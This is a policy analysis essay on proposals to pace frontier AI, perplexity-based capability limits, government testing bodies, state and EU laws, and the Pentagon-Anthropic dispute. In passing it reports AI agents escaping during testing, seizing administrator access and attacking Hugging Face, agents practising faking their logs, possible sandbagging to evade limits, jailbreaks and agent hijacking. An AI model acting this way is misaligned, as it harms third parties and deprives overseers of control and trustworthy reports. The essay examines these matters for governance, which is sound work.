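Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are longer than the waits, presumably because the rule applies to one model after another. But 126 days is much less than the year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing would gain. The exact numbers depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. The general conclusion that a waiting period gains little time is more reliable, because a developer's second-best model is usually only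 slightly worse than its best.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher about the 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous levels of capability. The waits would then add only 84 days in total, even if all capability research stopped during each one. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving more slowly through fog near the Grand Canyon when the only safe choice is to stop the car. Amodei accurately calls the wait a small first step and an experiment, but one this small won't provide much safety.

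A legally required waiting period would also need careful wording to prevent evasion. A company could make many small improvements so that no single model was significantly more capable than the last. It could do its research with a nearly finished model before the waiting period began. It might also describe capability research as safety research, sometimes plausibly, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful. Embedded evaluators could catch some of this by reading records of which models researchers used and for what. That makes a waiting period easier to enforce than a general promise to slow down.

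If a developer sold a new model during the wait, a rival could use it for AI research unless the law bound the rival too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed nearly the opposite rule: developers would have to release a model publicly before using it for their own AI research. This would prevent companies from keeping their best research tools to themselves, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears that it would create perverse incentives. One danger is that developers would rush models to the public so they could start using them.

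If every developer has to wait, Anthropic slows down but roughly keeps its position relative to competitors, which it can't count on if it waits alone.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's leaders published two principles of their own. One is that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and loosen those limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The other is that a developer should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing, Constantin reports.

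The second principle, from OpenAI, puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Anthropic's draft bill put it on the government. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, OpenAI's rule would stop the developer, while Anthropic's draft would have let it continue. OpenAI's principle is stricter on paper, but the company's leaders want "shared" limits without saying whether these would be laws, so a developer might be able to ignore them.

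OpenAI proposes to measure capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, a language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token. If a model gives the three tokens that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4, and perplexity is 1 divided by that, or 4. This is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely options for each token. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score 1.

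In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, supports this measure by arguing that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of text. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ." Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. This is the main sacrifice OpenAI has made for its proposal so far. Anthropic published relative figures for its own models on 4 December.

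Perplexity has a clear advantage over computing power as a measure, because a limit on computing power becomes looser every year as developers find ways to train better models with the same number of chips. A commenter from METR, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought perplexity much better than computing power for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure for pacing. The disadvantage is that a regulator can measure perplexity only once there is a model to test, whereas it can find out how many chips a company plans to use before training begins.

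### Could anyone enforce a perplexity limit?

*Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) raises several technical objections. One is that models divide text into tokens differently, which changes their perplexity. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each needs 2,000 bits to correct its guesses. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, it needs 2 bits per token and its perplexity is 2², or 4. If the other splits it into 800 tokens, it needs 2.5 bits per token and its perplexity is about 5.7. A simple solution is to divide the bits by the number of characters instead. If the passage has 4,000 characters, both models need half a bit per character.

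The score also depends on the text used in the test. A model trained mostly on computer code will predict code well and poetry badly. A regulator could test every developer's model on the same mixed collection of text, kept secret so that no model could memorise it in training. Embedded evaluators could run the test. A developer that wanted to stay under a limit might try to make its model look worse than it is, so the evaluators would need access to the real model and its training records.

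O'Shei's most serious objection is that perplexity is a poor guide to what an agent will do once it can use passwords and tools. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in honesty or hacking skill. Pachocki's measure also applies to a model after pretraining, but later training can make the model far better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. The number of agents also matters. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents together achieved what one probably couldn't have, and a limit on each model's perplexity would not limit how many copies a company runs.

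Perplexity also doesn't give a natural way to compare models with people. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than humans, yet nobody would have called those models superintelligent. OpenAI would need other evidence to decide which perplexity score indicates ability too far above human level.

Perplexity could still be a useful warning sign. If a developer's score suddenly improved, a regulator could require more tests before the company continued, such as tests for hacking, deception and whether people can follow the model's reasoning. O'Shei wants checks of this kind, and OpenAI's emphasis on monitoring is consistent with them. Regulators would use perplexity to decide when to look closely at a model, and would rely on other evidence to decide whether to stop it.

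OpenAI's leaders write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Taken literally, this would mean giving up the company's central goal if safety research failed. But the pledge does not yet constrain the company, because it has no numerical threshold, no one to check compliance and no penalty. Pachocki has argued, according to Outlook Business, that AI laboratories can't address the risks alone and need stronger cooperation with governments. Altman also told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards. OpenAI therefore seems to want governments involved, but another voluntary accord would satisfy everything it has asked for.

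### What the other developers want

Parekh reports that within hours of Amodei's September essay, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed its plan for pacing, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Their support for the plan doesn't commit their companies to any particular law.

Developers disagreed over California's SB 1047, which would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Elon Musk supported it, and Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed or criticised it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill's enforcement, then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Microsoft had gone further in principle in 2023 by proposing that a government agency license the most powerful models. Developers' views may well have changed since, because the models have become much more dangerous.

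The table compares the companies' most prominent requests. A dash means that a company hasn't made a specific one.

| Company | Legal authority | Expertise and security help | Money or guarantees | Public ownership or share of gains | Would the duties bind? | Who would enforce them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Power to block training, internal use and release, plus a waiting period | Help against theft and copying of models | Wage insurance and income support for workers | Higher capital gains taxes, and investment accounts that could hold AI shares | Yes | Government, with licensed testers |
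| **OpenAI** | Shared limits on capability, possibly in law | Cooperation on safety standards | A tax credit for data centres, and loan guarantees for chip factories | A public wealth fund, and reportedly a 5% government stake | Unclear | Not specified |
| **Google** | A global pact on human control | — | — | — | Unclear | Not specified |
| **Microsoft** | Licences for the most powerful models (2023) | — | — | — | Yes, as proposed in 2023 | A licensing agency |
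| **Meta** | — | — | — | — | No, under the White House accord | Its own board and a hired auditor |
| **xAI** | Pacing, in principle | — | — | — | Unclear | Not specified |

Anthropic also wants the government to use its power against foreign competitors. Amodei would pair the five principles with stronger controls on chip exports, a ban on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Mowshowitz names MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as bills that he supports for this purpose. These measures would make it safer for American developers to slow down and would also protect Anthropic's sales. Anthropic would lose little from them, since it already refuses to sell to companies based in China.

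A company with empty cells may still want something from the government. Google, Microsoft and Meta have large, profitable businesses and need less help with borrowing than OpenAI does, and any of them may ask for things in private. Anthropic's draft bill was private until Politico obtained it, and it was much less demanding than the essays Amodei had published. Lawmakers could ask each company for the exact wording it would support on who can stop a model, how quickly, and on what evidence.

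## Can governments do what companies cannot?

Even precise wording would achieve little unless the government backing it knew what to look for and could act in time. Governments have several powers that no developer has, but their record of using them on frontier AI is short and mixed.

### What only a state can do

A state can impose a rule on every company that does business in its territory, including those that never signed a voluntary promise. A court can fine any company that breaks the rule and seize its assets if it refuses to pay, which rivals tempted to rush can't do to one another.

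Governments can also demand information. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ calculations, along with the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Presidents can issue and revoke such orders quickly, which is a good reason to write the reporting requirement into a statute.

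Some dangers are hard for a company to recognise. US law treats much of the knowledge needed to design a nuclear weapon as secret, even if a private citizen works it out alone, so Anthropic's staff can't easily tell which of Claude's answers would help a bomb maker. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, can tell, and it tested Claude and helped Anthropic build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the filter was right 96% of the time in early tests. The figure may be lower with real users, but the project showed that officials can share what they know without handing over the secrets.

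Governments can also bargain with one another. If the United States wants China to slow down its developers, it can offer lower tariffs or more chips in return. No American developer has anything comparable to offer.

### Protecting model weights from foreign states

AI developers most clearly need government help when the attacker is another government. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and colleagues, examines this threat. It lists 38 ways to steal a model, from tricking an employee into revealing a password to planting compromised hardware in a data centre, and sorts attackers into five groups by their approximate resources.

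| Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amateur** | 1 | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| **Lone professional** | 1 | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| **Criminal gang or insider** | 10 | Months | Up to $1 million |
| **Ordinary operation by a leading state agency** | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| **Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states** | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

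A developer could keep out amateurs and many criminals with well-known measures, such as storing the model weights in few places and letting few people access them. But in 2024 no developer, whatever it spent, could have stopped a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. RAND concluded that stopping one would take new security technology and probably help from the national security community. A counterintelligence service has a better chance than a company, which can't intercept a foreign agency's messages and may never learn that a spy has recruited one of its engineers.

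Defences have improved since then. Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4 with more than 100 measures, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, it would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. However, Anthropic did not claim that these measures would stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

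Attacks also take less human work than they used to. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully, and that the model had done 80–90% of the work. RAND measured attackers partly by how many skilled people they had. If agents can replace most of those people, a criminal gang may now be able to carry out an operation that needed a hundred of them in 2024.

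The RAND study was mostly about human thieves, but AI models can now break into systems too. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. Developers therefore have to restrict their models' access as carefully as their employees', which they can do without government help.

### The British and American testing bodies

A government can use its powers well only if it has people who understand the models. Britain and the US both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 and have since renamed them.

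| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Perhaps a few dozen |
| **Budget** | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2026 |
| **Access to models** | Voluntary | Voluntary, under agreements with developers |
| **Power to block a model** | None | None |

Britain's latest Budget provides another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That money must also protect schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute will get only part of it.

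The British institute has published some of the best public evidence on how fast the dangers are growing. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models could complete about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from less than a tenth in late 2023. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish its simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no defenders trying to stop the attack, as a real company would.

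Some of the institute's results were encouraging. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that reliably get a model to answer forbidden questions. They needed about 10 minutes to find one that worked on questions about biological weapons for one model, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. But they found a jailbreak for every system they tested.

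The institute's directors were more pessimistic in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they knew of "no known methods" for making a model always act as its developer intends. They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would work on more capable systems. A testing body stands to gain when ministers worry about AI, but the letter is consistent with what happened at OpenAI in July.

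The American centre has found serious flaws with far less money. In 2025 its testers discovered two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Later that year the centre tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure of these models complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The commerce secretary promptly used the results to promote American AI. That doesn't make the results wrong, but a testing body that reports to a department responsible for exports will struggle to persuade foreigners that it is neutral.

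The main weakness of both bodies is that they need permission to test models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, but note that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September the White House asked American developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Amodei had called for outside scrutiny that month, but a developer's support for foreign testing helps little if its own government objects.

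### Laws in force and on the way

Several governments have moved beyond voluntary testing. The US still has no federal law like those below and relies on the White House accord for similar promises. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the newer state laws, and *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the European penalties.

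| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | Penalty and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general can sue |
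| **New York RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation. Registration has opened |
| **Illinois SB 315** (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 | Not yet in force |
| **EU AI Act** (duties for general-purpose models since August 2025) | Anyone who offers such models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful | Assess and reduce serious risks, keep models secure and report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic |

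The fines in California and New York are far too small to slow anyone down. Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX alone costs about $1.7 million an hour, which is more than a $1 million fine. The European maximum is much more serious. A 3% fine on the $20 billion a year that OpenAI was earning in late 2025 would be $600 million. The state laws could still hurt a company's reputation, and an executive who signs a false report risks more than the fine.

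California's law mostly requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they decide what it contains. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had complied. Whether or not it had, a law like this gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Illinois's audits should help because an outsider will at least compare the framework with what the company does.

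The definition of an incident can also leave out alarming events. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents practised faking their logs, which might qualify, though the company's lawyers could dispute that. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model attacks a computer that its developer has no permission to use.

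Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, criticizes many state AI laws for resting on little evidence, collecting too little data on whether they work, and lacking a sunset clause, which would make them expire unless lawmakers renewed them. For example, Utah and Washington legislators want AI companions to remind users as often as every hour that they are talking to a machine, but users may learn to ignore the reminders. Frazier is right that lawmakers should check whether their laws work. But a sunset clause also lets a company's lobbyists kill a good law by persuading lawmakers to do nothing, so a compulsory review would be safer for frontier AI.

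Frazier also reports that start-ups doubt that the $500 million threshold protects them from compliance costs. These costs could reach them indirectly, for instance if a large customer or supplier insisted on the same paperwork. Still, publishing a framework and reporting incidents costs much less than training a frontier model, so these laws probably don't do much to protect the largest developers from competition.

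### Europe's first test case

Among government bodies that can impose heavy penalties, the European Commission is the first to pursue developers over the summer's escapes. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In October the office sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said such requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

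In July, OpenAI could decide what METR was allowed to investigate, but the law already lets the European Commission fine a company just for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. The Commission can also test a model itself and, as a last resort, order the company to withdraw it from the European market.

Bloomberg's sources said formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents broke into any organisation based in the EU.

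Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified the main legal problem as whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never meant to sell the research model behind most of the attacking agents, so some lawyers think the incident was outside the Commission's authority.

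The Commission can reasonably answer that the Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may come from *developing* them, a duty that would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. Besides, OpenAI was already selling a version of the model that the other agents ran on. The research exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions either, though OpenAI can say that it never intended to test anything on Hugging Face's servers. The Commission also has a timing problem, because the attack took place about three weeks before its enforcement powers began.

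A narrow reading of the exemption would make the Act much weaker. It would require companies to be careful with the models they sell, whose safeguards held up fairly well in 2026, but not with the ones that did the damage. The EU courts may take years to decide the question. The EU's governments and Parliament could avoid the wait by amending the Act so that the exemption ends as soon as a model being tested can reach the internet.

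### Agreements across borders

Britain has chosen to seek an international agreement on AI before passing its own law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to sign a "Manchester Compact" with four aims. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' risk management. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

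The aim of human control is hard to reconcile with the institute's letter. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what people want, no developer can promise human control of the most capable systems. The compact would then either require companies to stop at the level they can control, a very strong rule, or let them try their best, which they say they already do. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Burnham has asked the institute to draft standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, and how those standards handle this problem will matter more than the four aims.

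The G20 works by consensus and can't punish a member that breaks a commitment. Governments can also easily stay out of joint statements. Britain and the US declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, though China signed it.

Some British politicians doubt that voluntary commitments are enough even at home. In September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether they were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face and what incidents developers had to report (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Britain could pass a law giving its institute the right to test models sold in the country and still negotiate a compact. Other countries might take the compact more seriously if Britain already required what it was asking of them.

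The US and China have made a narrower promise. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words, but the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Trump uses the terms interchangeably, so the difference probably means little.

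In November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China would share testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi then agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, though the US had tightened its limits on chip exports just beforehand (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI*, 2026). Neither government has published guardrails that would make a developer change anything.

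A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power grid, Chinese officers might take this for an act of war, and a quick call from Washington could persuade them otherwise. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A hotline also works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

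A government using the hotline also needs to know what has happened. In July OpenAI took nine days to realise that the agents inside Hugging Face were its own. If the victim had been a Chinese utility, the US government would have had nothing to report for those nine days, and might have sincerely denied any American involvement. A hotline therefore depends on laws that make developers monitor their models and report incidents to their government quickly. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency, and rehearsing a case like this one would be a good way to start.

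### The case against relying on governments

*Why we can't rely on governments to handle AI safety* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes the China expert Samm Sacks, who observed that cyber vulnerabilities "don't map neatly onto state borders." A company can correct a flaw in its model everywhere at once, while a regulator's orders usually apply only within its own country. This is a good reason not to rely on national governments alone, but it doesn't justify leaving everything to companies. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, who ran the US communications regulator under President Obama, argues the opposite, that the public needs a way to make AI laboratories decide in its interest (Wheeler, 2026).

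Governments can be slow to regulate AI, but they can act very quickly when the law and the staff are already in place. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026, by which time AI companies had gone through several generations of models. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, however, California's banking regulator closed it on a Friday morning, and federal officials had guaranteed its deposits by Sunday evening. They could do this because Congress had decided decades earlier who takes over a failing bank. Since legislatures are slow, there is reason to create emergency powers before they are needed.

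Expertise is harder to secure through legislation. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is excellent pay for a civil servant but far less than a frontier developer pays a good researcher. It has still hired strong people, partly because some want to work on safety outside a company. The risk is that they later leave for one, or that advisers hold roles in both government and industry. In her letter to the minister, Onwurah also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She called this a clear conflict of interest.

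A regulator without enough experts may let companies check themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's model for an AI regulator, left much of the safety review of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Amodei's comparison is still fair, since flying is extremely safe overall. But an AI agency would be more tempted to delegate, because AI changes faster than aircraft do. Private testers could supply some of the missing expertise if the government, not the developer, chose them.

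### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments may also use their power over AI companies for purposes other than safety. The clearest example is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave the company until 27 February to agree.

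Amodei refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. The US had previously reserved such treatment for firms linked to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

The Pentagon said that it had no plans for either of the forbidden uses. It argued that elected leaders and the law should set the limits on the armed forces, and that a commander shouldn't have to wonder during an operation whether a supplier will object. Anthropic replied that today's models aren't reliable enough to choose targets alone. It also argued that the law hasn't kept up with AI, since agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and a model could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei noted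 that officials had also threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which is inconsistent with treating the company as a danger to national security.

Both sides had a point about the contract. No citizen elected Anthropic, and the Pentagon was free to buy from somebody else, just as Anthropic was free not to sell. But the government went well beyond changing suppliers by trying to damage Anthropic's business with others. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

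The dispute makes the proposed power to block models look more dangerous. An administration willing to label a domestic company a security risk over a contract might also declare that company's next model unsafe. The White House's September request to withhold models from British testers applied similar but milder pressure, and it is harder to challenge because nobody issued a formal order. Yet Amodei asked for a blocking power in June and again in November, after seeing what an angry government could do to Anthropic, so he evidently thinks unregulated AI is the greater danger.

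### Could governments become too powerful?

A government that controlled the most capable AI could also become a danger to its own citizens. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that seizing or keeping power illegally has always required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse. If AI systems could do most of those people's work, a small group might need almost no one else's cooperation. Anthropic's ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would have kept it out of two of the tools most useful to such a group.

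Davidson and colleagues recognise that the same argument applies to companies. A chief executive with the best model and secret control over its behaviour could attempt something similar, and voters can't remove a chief executive, so keeping governments weak would not solve the problem. It makes more sense to give a regulator the power to stop a dangerous model without giving it, or the military, control over what the model does.

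The power to stop a model can also be limited without preventing officials from acting fast. US federal courts issue temporary restraining orders without hearing from the other side, but these normally expire after 14 days unless the court extends them. If a law treated a dangerous model the same way, officials could shut it down within hours and would then have to justify the shutdown to a judge with evidence. A wrongly accused developer would lose about two weeks of use, the same wait Anthropic has already accepted before using each new frontier model in its research.

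## How do different parties read the companies' appeals?

Many people's first question about a power to shut down AI models is why a company would want a regulator to have it over the company's own products. Dario Amodei answered briefly on CBS's *Sunday Morning* on 13 September 2026, the day after he published his first essay on pacing, saying that "the government and the public needs to have a stake" in AI.

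### What did "stake" mean?

CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei called the speed of AI development a "warning sign" in the interview and said "We need to slow down". He also said the industry had lied about the risks for too long. Rupar (2026), a journalist who posted the remark about a stake that morning, quotes the words around it. Just before the remark, Amodei said he had always found it "very strange that this technology is being built by a private company". Immediately after the word "stake", he added, "And that's why we've supported regulation." He seems to have meant that the public should have a say in AI.

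Anthropic's CEO had taken a similar position in June. TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO* reports that he would not have chosen for private companies to lead the development of AI, since governments had helped build almost every earlier major technology. But he didn't want the government to take over Anthropic, and he was afraid of leaving the technology to either companies or the government.

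A stake can also mean a shareholding, and politicians had been discussing government shareholdings since the start of summer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that President Trump, like Senator Bernie Sanders, was open to partial government ownership of AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," Trump told reporters on 5 June. OpenAI had reportedly considered giving the government 5% of its shares. Someone following this news could reasonably wonder whether Amodei was offering shares or asking the government to buy some. If the government bought new shares from Anthropic, taxpayers' money would go to the company.

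The remark therefore supports three interpretations. The first is that Amodei was arguing for regulation, which his next sentence supports. The second is that he was seeking taxpayers' money. This reading relies on the other meaning of "stake", and there is better evidence for the suspicion elsewhere, such as the industry's debts. The third is that he was inviting state control. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, took a milder view for the conservative site Townhall, describing the idea as joint governance instead of sole government control. Kyrylenko, writing about government shareholdings in general, feared that any such stake would move economic decisions to Washington.

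### People who believe the warnings

VandeHei and Allen point out that most businesses have fought limits on competition, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI are begging for them. "Maybe we should believe them," they conclude. They also quote Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, as saying that "there is no path forward without regulation." In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the newsletter writer saanyaojha rejects the familiar charge that Amodei was frightening people to protect his market position, and sees instead "a genuine obligation" to describe what Amodei thought was coming.

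The best evidence that the appeals are sincere is that the warnings began before Amodei and Sam Altman ran AI companies that could gain from them. Amodei writes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. Altman called for regulation of advanced AI on his blog in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI.

Some people who believe the warnings want to go much further than the companies. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced in a post that he had resigned from Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives". The post had 165 million views, according to *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Patriot Post column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson. That month Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development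 and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The bill would also ban systems with listed "precursor" traits. Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that this would make existing AI illegal. Congress has not passed the bill, and Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. This is much closer to what Amodei has asked for, though Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement rather than ban it.

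On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the executives' own statements that AI could threaten humanity. The plaintiffs will have difficulty showing that they can sue, because California generally lets private parties sue under its unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property, and fear of a future catastrophe may not be enough.

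Eight weeks earlier, subscribers had sued three of the same companies and SpaceX's AI business for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Both sets of plaintiffs used the executives' public statements as evidence. Speaking frankly about AI risk can therefore give plaintiffs evidence, so companies that say less may be safer in court.

Sanders, Casar and the nonprofits can press Amodei on why he is building AI if it is this dangerous. He has put the chance of civilisational collapse at 10–25%. He replies that the danger depends on how developers build AI, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that Anthropic's work makes disaster less likely. He also writes that if Anthropic concluded AI could not be built safely, "we would stop." He could sincerely hold all of these views, but they let him issue grave warnings while continuing to sell the product.

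### Rules that only large companies can afford

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve the firms they govern, often by burdening smaller rivals. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote in a post that VandeHei and Allen quote. He also said the rules would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses are adopting.

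If audits and evaluators cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on them, but a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Sacks therefore has a good argument against applying the same rules to everyone. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

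Sacks also argued that AI companies can slow down without the government's permission, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). One company certainly can, but problems arise when several agree to slow down together, and the subscribers sued four days after Bolt's article appeared. Sacks also has his own interests as a venture capitalist, because venture capitalists invest in the start-ups that would struggle most with these costs.

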